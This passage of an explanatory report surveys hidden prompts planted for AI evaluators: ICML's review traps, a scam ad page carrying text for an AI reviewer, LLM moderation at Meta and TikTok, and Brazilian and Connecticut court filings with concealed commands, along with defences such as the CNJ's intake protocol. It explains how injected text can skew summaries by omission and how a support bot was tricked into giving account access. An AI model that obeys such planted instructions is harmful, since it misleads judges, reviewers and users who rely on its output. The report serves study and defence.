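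Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He found a hidden prompt in the first of the eight papers assigned to him, assumed that its authors had put it there, and marked the paper for rejection. He reversed this only after finding another prompt in a second paper and reading about the trap online. He thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without correcting it. The NeurIPS committee said that when reviewers asked, it was telling them not to penalise the papers, but this does not help authors whose reviewers never ask.

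Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. She called it a "poor mechanism" that might remove some bad reviews but would not solve the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers take too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of a failing system.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who led the effort at ICML and helped to develop the method, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and had identified hundreds of offenders. He also reported overwhelming support from researchers, who he said were fed up with colleagues passing off a chatbot's output as a review. His claim about the method is well supported. His claim about researchers' support is less certain, because he is responsible for the policy, and people who approve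 of it are perhaps more likely to tell him so than people whose papers he has just rejected. Neither claim addresses Auer's complaint that innocent authors can come under suspicion.

By December 2026 ICML's organisers, including Shah, had come somewhat closer to the critics' view. In their account of the survey, Agarwal and colleagues write that rules about particular uses of LLMs are hard to enforce. They suggest that conferences may do better with clearer guidance, stronger norms and better incentives for reviewers.

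As an alternative, ICLR punishes bad reviews instead of looking for AI. Reviewers must disclose any use of an LLM, and those whose reviews contain false claims or invented references can have their own submissions rejected, whether or not AI wrote the review. Detectors are used only to help select reviews for senior reviewers to examine. This approach doesn't alter anyone's paper, but it would not catch a plausible, well-written review that a hidden command had made too generous.

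### Are the two practices morally alike?

Both authors and conferences have hidden instructions in papers, relying on reviewers' chatbots to follow them. An author might ask why this is misconduct for authors if conferences may do it.

The most obvious difference between prompts hidden by authors and those hidden by conferences is their purpose. Suppose a reviewer breaks the rules by uploading a paper to a language model. If the author has hidden a request for praise in it, the paper gets a better review than it deserves, the review counts towards acceptance, and the breach goes unnoticed. The author then benefits from the reviewer's misconduct at the expense of competing authors. If the conference has hidden a request for two particular phrases, the organisers can identify the review and delete it, so the misconduct doesn't affect the decision. ICML drew this distinction in its 2025 statement,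 months before it used a trap itself, when it described prompts that detect AI use as acceptable.

AI reviewers are more often too kind than too harsh, which weakens the argument that authors who insert prompts are acting in self-defence. Poisot complained that an algorithm's negative review can damage a researcher's career. If that were the usual result, there would be some case for a prompt that cancelled it out, though the author would still be judging in their own cause. In Keuper's study, however, human reviewers gave papers acceptable ratings 43% of the time, while most of the models that followed the review form did so more than 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of real ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores than human reviews of the same paper and increased its chance of acceptance. Some models are harsher, such as GPT-5.4, which scored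 ICLR papers about half a point below human reviewers. Even so, most authors whose reviewer secretly uses a chatbot have probably gained from it without inserting a prompt.

The defence fails completely where AI review is official. Lin describes how the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI-generated review, without a score, to the human reviews of every paper for its 2026 meeting. An author who hides a request for praise in a paper submitted there can't claim to be exposing a reviewer who broke the rules.

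The conferences' conduct is easier to defend, but their marks can still cause harm. Organisers change a document that carries someone else's name, and the author can suffer for it, as Auer's first verdict shows. ICML marked every paper, so its instruction may also have put stray phrases into the reviews of people who were allowed to use an LLM. A conference can reduce these harms by announcing in advance that its review copies contain marks. A conference that did this would catch fewer people, but ICML still caught 506 when its method was widely known.

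ICML will apply the permissive policy to every paper in 2027. Reviewers will be allowed to upload papers to an LLM that meets the conference's privacy rules, so a hidden mark that reveals an upload will no longer prove misconduct. Hidden commands from authors will also have more chances to reach a model. Reviewers are supposed to judge papers without the model's help, but more than a third of those who worked under this policy in 2026 admitted going beyond what it allowed.

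## Content moderation and advertising review

Social media companies check posts and advertisements against their own rules and remove or restrict those that break them. The submitter is a user or an advertiser, and the verdict determines whether other people see the material. Platforms automated much of this work years ago but have only recently begun using LLMs for it.

### A written policy and a post

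An LLM moderator receives a written policy and a post in the same prompt. The policy might forbid advertisements that promise to cure a disease, with definitions of its terms and a list of exceptions. The model returns a label, such as "allowed" or "prohibited", and sometimes a reason. Other software then publishes the post, removes it or sends it to a person. The company's staff can change a rule by editing the policy, and the model will apply the new wording to the next post.

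The older tool is a *classifier*. Engineers train it on many posts that people have already labelled, and it learns which features go with each label. It can then estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Changing the policy usually requires labelling more examples and retraining the classifier. Like the scoring engine in Texas, it has no instructions that a post could override.

People can still fool a classifier, for example with slang it has not learned. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that classifiers struggle with satire and changing language, while LLMs are supposed to grasp nuance better. But a model that can interpret an unfamiliar phrase can also understand a sentence addressed to it. Meta has trained its LLM moderators on past human decisions, which doesn't necessarily remove that ability.

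### From a proposal to half of Meta's reviews

OpenAI proposed in August 2023 that platforms use GPT-4 as a moderator. Policy experts would label a small set of examples, compare their labels with GPT-4's and ask the model to explain any differences. If the policy was ambiguous, they would rewrite it and try again. OpenAI said this could cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

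By May 2025, Meta was saying that LLMs had begun to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that these systems use LLMs. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals from users who lost their accounts.

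The change was faster than "the next few years" suggested. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that LLMs had taken over half of all human review requests. Meta wanted to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that the plan covers advertisements as well as posts, but its title is misleading because the 90% refers to review tasks, not staff.

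Meta has also been changing its moderation model. The Financial Times reported that the company had used Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark. Two models can differ greatly in how easily a submitter can manipulate them, as the résumé experiments showed, so Meta can't assume that tests on one apply to the other.

TikTok seems to be at an earlier stage. It wrote in its *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general in April, that it was "starting to use" LLMs alongside keyword lists and models that recognise images and sounds. Its statistics therefore describe automation in general. According to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from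 6,354 in October 2024.

### A scam page with a message for the reviewer

An advertisement usually links to a web page that the advertiser controls, and an AI reviewer may read that page too. In a 2026 report, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page that sold "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained text, invisible to people, that was apparently meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 had first reported the page in December 2025 and believed it was the first known case of its kind.

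Unit 42 found an attempt to get past AI advertising review, which its heading overstates as a "bypass". The researchers write that they know of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advertising checker in use. Their report does not establish that an AI reviewer read the page, or that it approved a scam because of the hidden text.

The attempt is still evidence that the scammer thought a language model might be checking advertisements, because the text would have been pointless otherwise. A hidden list of skills in a résumé, by contrast, might be meant for a keyword filter.

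We can't tell from one page how common such attempts are, and the largest search for them left out social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched between two and three billion web pages a month for planted instructions, including blogs, forums and comment sections.

Hutchinson reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking another of Meta's AI systems, its support bot, into giving them access. The bot was not a moderator and could do things that a moderator can't, but the incident makes it harder to assume that a large company's live systems will resist a determined attacker.

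### Trying again after a rejection

Unlike a job applicant, someone posting on social media can find out almost at once whether a post has gone up, change it and try again, often from an account without their real name. TikTok checks content before it appears and, when it removes something, tells the user why. Honest users need that explanation to appeal, but scammers can also use it to learn what to change.

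Suppose a trick has a 1% chance of getting past the model on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same text may gain nothing if the model rejects it every time, while a submitter who learns from each rejection could succeed sooner than these figures imply. A test that tries each attack only once will tend to underestimate what a persistent submitter can do.

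Platforms have some advantages over employers and teachers. They can see the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and TikTok bans accounts that repeatedly break its rules. An advertiser has to pay, which makes it harder to remain anonymous and start again. TikTok may also send a video to a human moderator once it has attracted many views, so prohibited material that gets through may be removed if it becomes popular. This helps less against fraud, because a scam can ruin people without becoming popular.

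For anyone worried about manipulation, the 94.1% figure also understates how much goes unread, because it covers removals and a manipulator wants approval. If TikTok's automated systems find no violation, users can view the content, and a moderator may never look at it unless someone reports it or it spreads.

### Scams approved and lawful posts removed

A lot of money depends on advertising review. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters on internal Meta documents, describe a May 2025 presentation in which the company's safety staff estimated that one in three successful scams in the United States were connected to Meta's platforms. The estimate predates most of the move to LLMs, and a connection doesn't mean that advertising review failed each time.

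According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The other 8%, almost 13 million advertisements, stayed up until someone reported them. These figures exclude scam advertisements that Meta never identified.

The opposite mistake is to remove a post that broke no rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the company's precision as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. *Precision* is the share of the content Meta acted against that had broken its rules, so about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower because it is a share of all posts, most of which are never removed. But Meta counts its posts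 in hundreds of billions, so even a rate below 0.1% could mean more than 100 million wrong removals.

Social Media Today reports that TikTok claims higher precision for its automated decisions in the EU, at 97.6% in the second half of 2025. At TikTok's volume, that would still mean roughly 2.5 million mistakes in six months. Neither company's figure covers only decisions made by LLMs.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems often remove posts they should leave alone, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some moderation teams have lost a third or half of their staff, which makes mistakes harder to correct. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship,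 recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The group can count only the takedowns it hears about, and its figures don't show whether AI caused them. Meta denies any political bias.

Someone other than the author might also deliberately get a post removed. If a moderation model reads the replies to a post for context, a business rival could leave a reply containing text aimed at the model, and the model might then judge the original post to be prohibited. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that both the owner of a web page and its contributors can plant instructions in it. It is unclear whether anyone has used this to silence a rival on a large platform.

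The victim would be in much the same position as the authors whose paper Sören Auer marked for rejection because of a prompt that the conference had added. The removal notice would refer to the victim's own post, and an appeal might fail if the reviewer saw only that post. A platform could prevent this by having the model judge each post without the replies, but the model would then lose information that it sometimes needs, for example to tell harassment from a joke between friends.

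### The case for LLM moderators

The main argument for LLM moderators is that people make a lot of mistakes too. Meta says that in its latest tests LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. In other words, where people made 100 mistakes, the models made 87. That is a modest improvement, though an attractive one if the models also cost less. (The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars, and Meta disputes that cost is the reason.)

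Some narrower results are more impressive. Meta says that its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which existing teams had caught. A system that detects fake shopping sites reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only once it has consistently done better than existing methods. These are the company's own tests, and its employees complained to the Financial Times that it lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta doesn't say whether the test material included posts written to manipulate the model. A model could easily beat people on ordinary posts and still approve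 every advertisement that used a particular trick.

Language coverage is a stronger argument for the new systems. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta says the new ones work in the languages of 98% of people online. The employees' complaints suggest that accuracy outside English is poor, but people whose language had no moderation before may well be better off with mediocre moderation.

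TikTok argues that LLMs can be more consistent than human moderators. This is plausible because thousands of people will interpret a policy in slightly different ways. A single model applies one text, though irrelevant differences in wording may still change its decisions, as Chen and Xiao found with résumés. Any weakness in the model is also present in every decision it makes.

Automation also spares people from looking at disturbing material. TikTok says the number of videos its moderators removed for shocking and graphic content fell by 60% over 2024 as technology took on more of them. The company was only starting to use LLMs well after that, so the fall is evidence for automation in general rather than for LLMs in particular. But the benefit is uneven. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) observes that many of the workers who helped train the AI, and often suffered for it, now seem likely to lose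 their jobs.

### What the platforms could check

Meta estimates precision from content it has already acted against (*Precision*, 2025), so the metric leaves out any scam that a model was manipulated into approving. *Prevalence*, an estimate of how much prohibited content people see, is more useful. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs. But it had said in March that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models do the moderating and the measuring, both may miss the same posts, which would make prevalence look lower than it is.

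Outsiders have had little success in getting better evidence. When TikTok proposed to cut moderation jobs in London, a committee of British MPs asked how it would keep users safe. TikTok answered without sharing its data or risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had "come up empty" when asked to show that the change would not increase the risks, as Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports. The European Commission has provisionally found that both TikTok and Meta gave researchers too little access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The EU has a public database in which platforms explain their moderation decisions, but it records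 only restrictions, so a scam that a model approved would not appear in it.

Platforms could largely determine from their own records whether text aimed at an AI reviewer helps advertisements get approved. They could search rejected advertisements, and the pages these linked to, for such text, then follow each advertiser's later submissions to see whether one was approved. Running the model on those submissions with and without the added text would show whether the text changed its decision.

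A random sample of approved advertisements would give a less biased estimate, but it would have to be large. If one approved advertisement in 10,000 contained hidden text, a company would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Starting with scams that a model approved and users later reported would take less work. Meta removed almost 13 million reported scam advertisements in 2025, and it could check any that it still holds for hidden text.

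## Courts and legal review

Lawyers and judges use LLMs to summarise filings, sort cases, draft text, and search contracts or evidence for relevant passages. Many of these documents come from a party who wants to win, though in court the opposing party receives them too.

### What courts use AI for

Most of the known cases of manipulation come from Brazil, where many courts have their own AI systems. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* describes several of these systems. The Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, has used a program called Victor since 2018 to sort appeals by legal theme. The state court of Mato Grosso launched LexIA in 2025. It automatically loads a case file into an LLM, and the court can change the underlying model, for example from Claude to Gemini. All the labour courts use a generative tool called Galileu to help draft rulings, according to Marques's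 *Prompt injection*. By 2023, a national repository called Codex held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents as plain text.

These facts describe what courts have available, but not what share of filings an LLM reads or how many judges rely on the result. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) describes US courts as increasingly adopting AI summarisation tools, but gives no figure.

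Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises court administration, requires human review of AI output and forbids courts from letting an AI system decide a case alone. Under these rules, a language model's judgment of a document should have no effect until a person has checked it.

### How a summary can decide a case

Suppose a customer sues a bank over charges on a loan. The bank's defence runs to 60 pages and includes, on page 41, a form on which the customer agreed to the charges. An LLM reads both sides' documents in one prompt and summarises them for the judge. Text hidden in the customer's filing leads the LLM to leave out the form. Every sentence of the summary is true. The judge makes the decision herself and rules for the customer.

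If the model had invented a fact, she might have caught it by looking up the page, but to catch an omission she would have to read the file, which the summary was meant to spare her. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge quoted in Techdirt, warned in 2025 that invisible instructions could "bias a summary, skew a compliance check, or nudge a triage ...". Triage means deciding which cases need attention first, and a tenant facing eviction can lose because the request for an urgent order waited too long.

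Massicano (2026), in *O comando escondido no PDF e a lição que o Supremo deixou*, compares hidden text to an invisible note on the back of a letter to a judge, addressed to the assistant who will summarise the letter. In most legal systems, one side may not lobby the judge privately, because the other side has to be able to answer. A party that hides text in a filing is trying to lobby the judge privately through the judge's software.

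The opponent's reply gives some protection, since the judge will normally have two accounts of the case to compare, but this doesn't help when the opponent hasn't replied. A filing in São Paulo contained hidden text about requests that a judge decides at the start of a case, often before hearing the defendant. The plaintiff in Connecticut wanted a default, which is a ruling against a party that has failed to respond or comply. Anyone looking for manipulation might start with these early and undefended stages.

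### From Parauapebas to other state courts

The first known Brazilian penalty came from a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A worker had sued for recognition of his employment, overtime and other payments, in a claim worth R$842,500.87. On 12 May 2026, by Sagin's account, the court granted part of the claim and fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250, because their initial filing contained text that a person could not see. They are jointly liable for the fine, which equals 52 months of Brazil's minimum wage. *Prompt injection em documentos judiciais* (Alcântara, 2026) dates the ruling to 13 May.

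Accounts differ on who found the text. Marques credits Galileu, while Sagin writes that the judge noticed irregularities in the document and that the ruling mentions Galileu. Both could be true if the software raised an alert and the judge then examined the file.

The hidden text was about how to answer the claim, so its most likely target was an AI tool used by the employer's lawyers, though a court's tool might also have read it. The employer never filed a defence, so the text cannot have weakened one. The judge held that this made no difference to guilt, because the offence was complete once the claimant's lawyers had filed the document, whether or not any AI read it. But the lack of actual harm was one reason the judge set the fine at half the legal maximum of 20%.

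Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that the lawyers said publicly that they disagreed with the fine and had meant to protect their client from AI. That explanation is hard to accept because the text would have protected the client mainly by making the other side's defence worse.

The judge also had to address a rule that normally exempts lawyers from this kind of fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. He or she reasoned that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they legitimately represent clients, and that sabotaging the court's systems is not part of representing a client. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar, finds the argument sound. Fining the lawyer also puts the penalty on the right person, since a client is unlikely to know what a lawyer's file contains. DOL's *Decisão judicial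 do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reports that the ruling has since influenced a case in the United States.

More cases followed within weeks. On 19 May Diego Marcussi, a judge in São Paulo, ordered a lawyer to explain hidden text in a filing against a bank. The lawyer had submitted the filing in 2025, so the text had gone unnoticed for at least four months. The court told Tavares that staff had found it through supervised use of the court's own AI tools. The lawyer's firm said it was still trying to trace the source of the text, because many people help to draft its documents. The next day the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, opened an inquiry into similar attempts on its own systems.

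On 29 May a judge in Ibirité, Minas Gerais, fined a lawyer R$8,100 for a hidden command that ran through all 20 pages of an appeal against Banco BMG. The bank's law firm had found the command and told the court. In June a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, imposed fines of R$32,800 on another lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused an urgent request to suspend that decision (PB Agora's *Caso inédito*, 2026), but the refusal is provisional and leaves the main appeal open.

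The bar can stop a lawyer from practising, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. That same month, the Rondônia branch of the Brazilian bar association (OAB) provisionally suspended a lawyer while it investigated hidden commands in a court filing. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the branch's president acted before the court had formally notified the bar, and that its council still had to approve the suspension.

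Courts also began to coordinate their response. In *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026), Acre's state court (Tribunal de Justiça do Acre) adopted two documents from elsewhere in Brazil: a note that treats hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation, and a security protocol for legal work. A lawyer who hid prompts in filings in two states could therefore expect a similar response in both.

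### The Supreme Federal Court and the Superior Court of Justice

The STF detected its first case in September. The lawyer represented a public servant who had lost her appointment in a dispute over hiring quotas. In *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, Macia (2026) reports that one of the lawyer's filings contained two identical hidden passages, with more than 400 words of argument for his client and a suggested outcome. When the online vote opened on 25 September, Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Their colleagues had not yet voted.

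The lawyer had already admitted what he did and accepted personal responsibility. He said his client knew nothing about it, and explained that he was distressed because the lower courts had not examined his argument. Zanin referred him to the bar and to federal prosecutors.

These passages were closer to data injection than most of the hidden text in Brazilian filings was, because much of their content was argument. A model that followed none of the commands in the filing might still have given the argument extra weight, and the other side could not have responded to an argument it never saw.

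Zanin said that he does not use AI to analyze cases. Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026) reports that the text came to light through a tool that the court's technology department had built to look for malicious interference.

On 1 October Moraes fined a second lawyer R$5,000 for hiding a command to AI in a petition (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023 (Freitas and Ramalho, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*). The court's own system again found the hidden text. Ferreira Júnior reports that the bar and prosecutors were asked to investigate (2026, *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA*).

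The hidden text seems intended to stop an AI tool from working on the filing, and reportedly did not ask for a favourable result. The lawyer says he did not know it was there and has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). His account is possible because lawyers often reuse old documents and can unknowingly copy hidden text from one to the next, as happens with résumé templates. A court that punishes the person who signed a filing is therefore sometimes punishing carelessness.

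RedeTV! also reports that the television programme *Fantástico*, in a broadcast on 1 November, counted 83 cases across state courts, the STJ and the STF. In one, a murder prosecution, a filing at the STJ contained hidden text on behalf of the defence. Ten days later, Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some cases twice.

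### The Connecticut "audit"

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court for alleged privacy violations, discrimination and other wrongs. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default containing hidden text addressed to any AI reading it. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that someone at the court noticed that two of his documents looked different from the others and examined them.

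The judge, Walter Spader Jr., ordered Elliott to show why he should not be sanctioned. Elliott's response contained more hidden text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, he filed two more documents with hidden messages, including a link to a comic video.

At the hearing, Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. He later told Koebler that nobody would ever find his text unless the court used AI. In that case, the text would reveal the AI use, which was the purpose of the audit.

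Instead, a person found the text without AI. The second half of the argument is also weak, because a system that obeyed the text would have produced an analysis agreeing with Elliott, and the only visible result might have been a default judgment in his favor. Lin's objection to the requests for praise hidden in research papers also applies here, since a real audit would use a harmless marker.

Spader rejected the explanation in a 14-page sanctions decision. He wrote that the court does not use AI to process documents, so Elliott's text had no AI to mislead. Like the judge in Parauapebas, he objected to the attempt itself. He reasoned that a filing depends on the reader seeing what the writer wrote, without "a second and hidden message" meant to change how the court reviews it. He compared the text to an automated agent secretly contacting a juror during a trial.

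Spader did not blame Elliott for using AI. He wrote that someone who can't afford a lawyer can now use it to find the relevant law and put together a readable document. That benefit gives courts a reason to punish concealment but not ordinary AI assistance.

### The judicial council's advice

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) responded to the first cases with *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), which its members approved on 9 June. The note makes recommendations to the courts and leaves punishment to individual judges. Its most useful idea is that protection should begin before the model reads anything.

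An *output filter* checks a model's answer before anyone sees it. It works well when engineers can specify exactly what the answer must not contain, such as a password, a sealed name or part of the court's own instructions. The council also suggests blocking language that sounds like a ruling if the tool is only meant to summarise. But a filter can't catch a summary that omits the bank's consent form, because the summary contains nothing forbidden and the filter doesn't compare it with the file.

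The council therefore wants courts to treat every filing as untrusted input. Before the model receives a document, a separate system would extract its text and record where each passage came from and whether a reader could see it. Summaries, searches and drafts would rely mainly on the visible text. The system would set suspicious text aside for a person to examine and record why it was flagged. In the STF's September case, the 400 words of hidden argument would have gone to a reviewer and stayed out of the summary.

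The council advises against silently deleting the suspicious text, although that would be simpler and would protect the model just as well. The text may be needed in an investigation. The judge needs it to decide on a penalty, and the accused lawyer may need it to show that it came from an old template. The council also wants the court to note in the case record that the text was found, so that the opposing side learns of it.

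Keeping hidden text matters even when nobody intended to deceive. A comment in the margin of a draft contract, or a deleted sentence that survives in the file, may be what the parties are arguing about. A court that discarded such text could destroy evidence, while an employer who discarded everything invisible in a résumé would lose very little.

The council recommends keeping a record of the model version, its instructions and its settings after an incident. The court could then generate the summary again with and without the hidden text. If the two versions differed, the judge could reconsider anything based on the one made with the hidden text. Sagin notes that proof of serious contamination might allow a decision to be annulled, and this comparison would be the natural way to provide that proof.

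The council also wants summaries to follow a fixed format that lists the main facts, requests, disputed points and uncertainties, preferably with page references. In the loan example, a field for each disputed point would make it harder for the model to omit the customer's consent, though the model could still dismiss the consent form in one line. The council accepts that page references do not eliminate manipulation, but warns that human supervision without such aids may become a formality.

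The intake design does little about slanted wording that everyone can see. It may also raise many false alarms, because court files contain many scanned pages, and the software that makes scans searchable adds text that readers don't see. The system has to check whether that text matches the page before treating it as suspect. The council expects courts to introduce the measures in stages, because introducing them all at once could overstretch the courts and produce only nominal compliance.

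### What the detected cases can tell us

The table compares the cases in which the way the text came to light is known at least in part.

| Case | Who found the text | Did the court use AI on the filing? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas, May | The judge or Galileu, depending on the account | Probably, through Galileu | R$84,250 |
| São Paulo, May | Court staff with AI tools | Yes, under supervision | None when the judge asked for an explanation |
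| Ibirité, May | The opposing law firm | Not reported | R$8,100 |
| Sousa, June | The judge | Not reported | R$32,800 |
| STF, September | The court's detection tool | For detection; Zanin says he uses none in his analysis | R$3,242, with two votes in favour on the first day |
| STF, October | The court's own system | For detection; any other use not reported | R$5,000 |
| Connecticut, July and August | A person at the court | No | Sanctions decision |

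In all seven cases, the hidden text was discovered. If hidden text slanted a summary and nobody noticed, the case would look like any other that the better side won. None of the seven establishes that hidden text changed a ruling, but cases where it was caught would be unlikely to establish that. Nor can we infer from them whether court systems usually resist such text. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models noticed the hidden text and pointed it out, while others did not.

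The number of known cases has also risen as courts have searched for them. Soon after the Parauapebas ruling, Sagin wrote that Brazilian courts generally relied on human review and record-keeping, and that public documents contained no evidence of automatic filters for hidden text. By September the STF had a tool built to detect it. Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice of the STJ, told Bonin that the systems in daily use all have barriers against this kind of fraud. The barriers caught 40 filings, but we can't judge how effective they are without knowing how many they missed.

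Even a tiny rate of manipulation would produce far more cases than Brazil has found. If one in a million of the documents that Codex held in 2023 contained a hidden command, there would be 3,600 of them. This is not an estimate of the real number, because most of those documents are older than LLMs and many did not come from the parties. Courts could use the archive to make a proper estimate by searching a random sample of recent filings, including cases where nobody suspected anything, and having people check the results. Sagin expects any future audit of the archive to find hidden text easily. A law paper, *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, argues that a court can breach the CNJ's rules on AI by failing to detect such text.

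The chance of getting caught also determines whether fines deter anyone. If courts caught one attempt in four, the average fine per attempt in the Parauapebas case would be about R$21,000, or 2.5% of the claim. A trick that raised the chance of winning the whole sum by more than 2.5 percentage points would be profitable, at least for lawyer and client together. The fines at the STF were much smaller. Suspension from practice probably deters lawyers more than any of these fines, because it threatens their whole income.

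### Contracts and evidence

Law firms and companies also use LLMs to evaluate documents, often ones supplied by an opponent. In a negotiation, one company sends a draft contract and the other may ask a model to list the risks. In American and English lawsuits, each side generally has to give the other relevant documents before trial, and the receiving firm uses software to find the important ones. In both situations, the side supplying the documents would like the model to overlook something. The Brazilian cases already include one in Parauapebas where text seems to have been written for an opponent's software, and an appeal in Ibirité where an opponent found such text.

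A court can order an inspection, search its own archive and publish a ruling that warns others, but no judge oversees the review of draft contracts. A law firm that finds hidden text in a draft may prefer to complain privately and finish the deal, and a firm that misses the text has nothing to report. The absence of well-known cases is therefore even weaker evidence that hidden text is rare in contracts than it is for court filings.

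The most dangerous error is a missed document. Suppose a company wants to buy a competitor and receives 5,000 of its contracts. The buyer's lawyers need to know which ones a customer can cancel if the business changes hands. The model flags 200 for them to read and clears the rest. If the seller has disguised ten important contracts so that the model clears them, the buyer may pay for customers who can cancel after the sale.

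Reviewers commonly check a random sample of the documents that the software has set aside. This measures ordinary error well but is a poor way to find a few deliberately disguised documents. A sample of 100 from the 4,800 would have only a 19% chance of including any of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the lawyers would need to read about 1,250. They would do better to read the largest customers' contracts in full, since a dishonest seller would most want to disguise those.

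Some features of legal work make manipulation harder than it is in hiring. Employees wrote most business documents before anyone expected a dispute, so planting text in them later means altering evidence. The customer or an old server may hold another copy, and comparing the two would expose the change. Lawyers who take part also risk their careers. A new draft contract lacks most of these protections, because its author knows who will read it and may guess that a model will read it first.

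Someone drafting a contract can also mislead a model without hidden text. Lawyers have long put unwelcome terms where readers are likely to overlook them, such as in a definition on page 3 that changes the meaning of a payment clause on page 70. A model that summarises clause by clause may describe both correctly but miss their combined effect. Because the other side could see every word, this may break no rule, and a client who signed on the strength of the summary would probably have to honour the contract.

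Sagin advises lawyers to do a simple check of a file by hand before giving it to an AI, and to keep the original if something looks wrong. This check takes seconds and catches most hidden text. A lawyer still has to read the contract to find terms that are visible but easily missed.

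## Financial and medical documents

Banks, insurers and investors often make financial decisions based on documents written by the other side, such as a borrower's loan file, a policyholder's claim, a supplier's invoice or a company's annual report. Hospitals and health insurers also rely on other people's documents, to treat patients and to decide on payments. A doctor reading a referral letter and the patient it describes both want good treatment. But an insurer can save money by refusing a payment request, while the clinic that sent it earns money if the insurer agrees.

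Evaluators in these fields have an advantage over those in schools because they can check some claims against outside sources. A lender can often check a borrower's income with a third party, but no outside record can establish how good an essay is.

### Writing for the word counters

American public companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, which posts them online. Investment funds used software to analyze these reports long before ChatGPT. The software commonly counted how many words in a report were on a published list of negative words, and funds treated a high count as a bad sign. A company that knew the list could lower its count by choosing other words.

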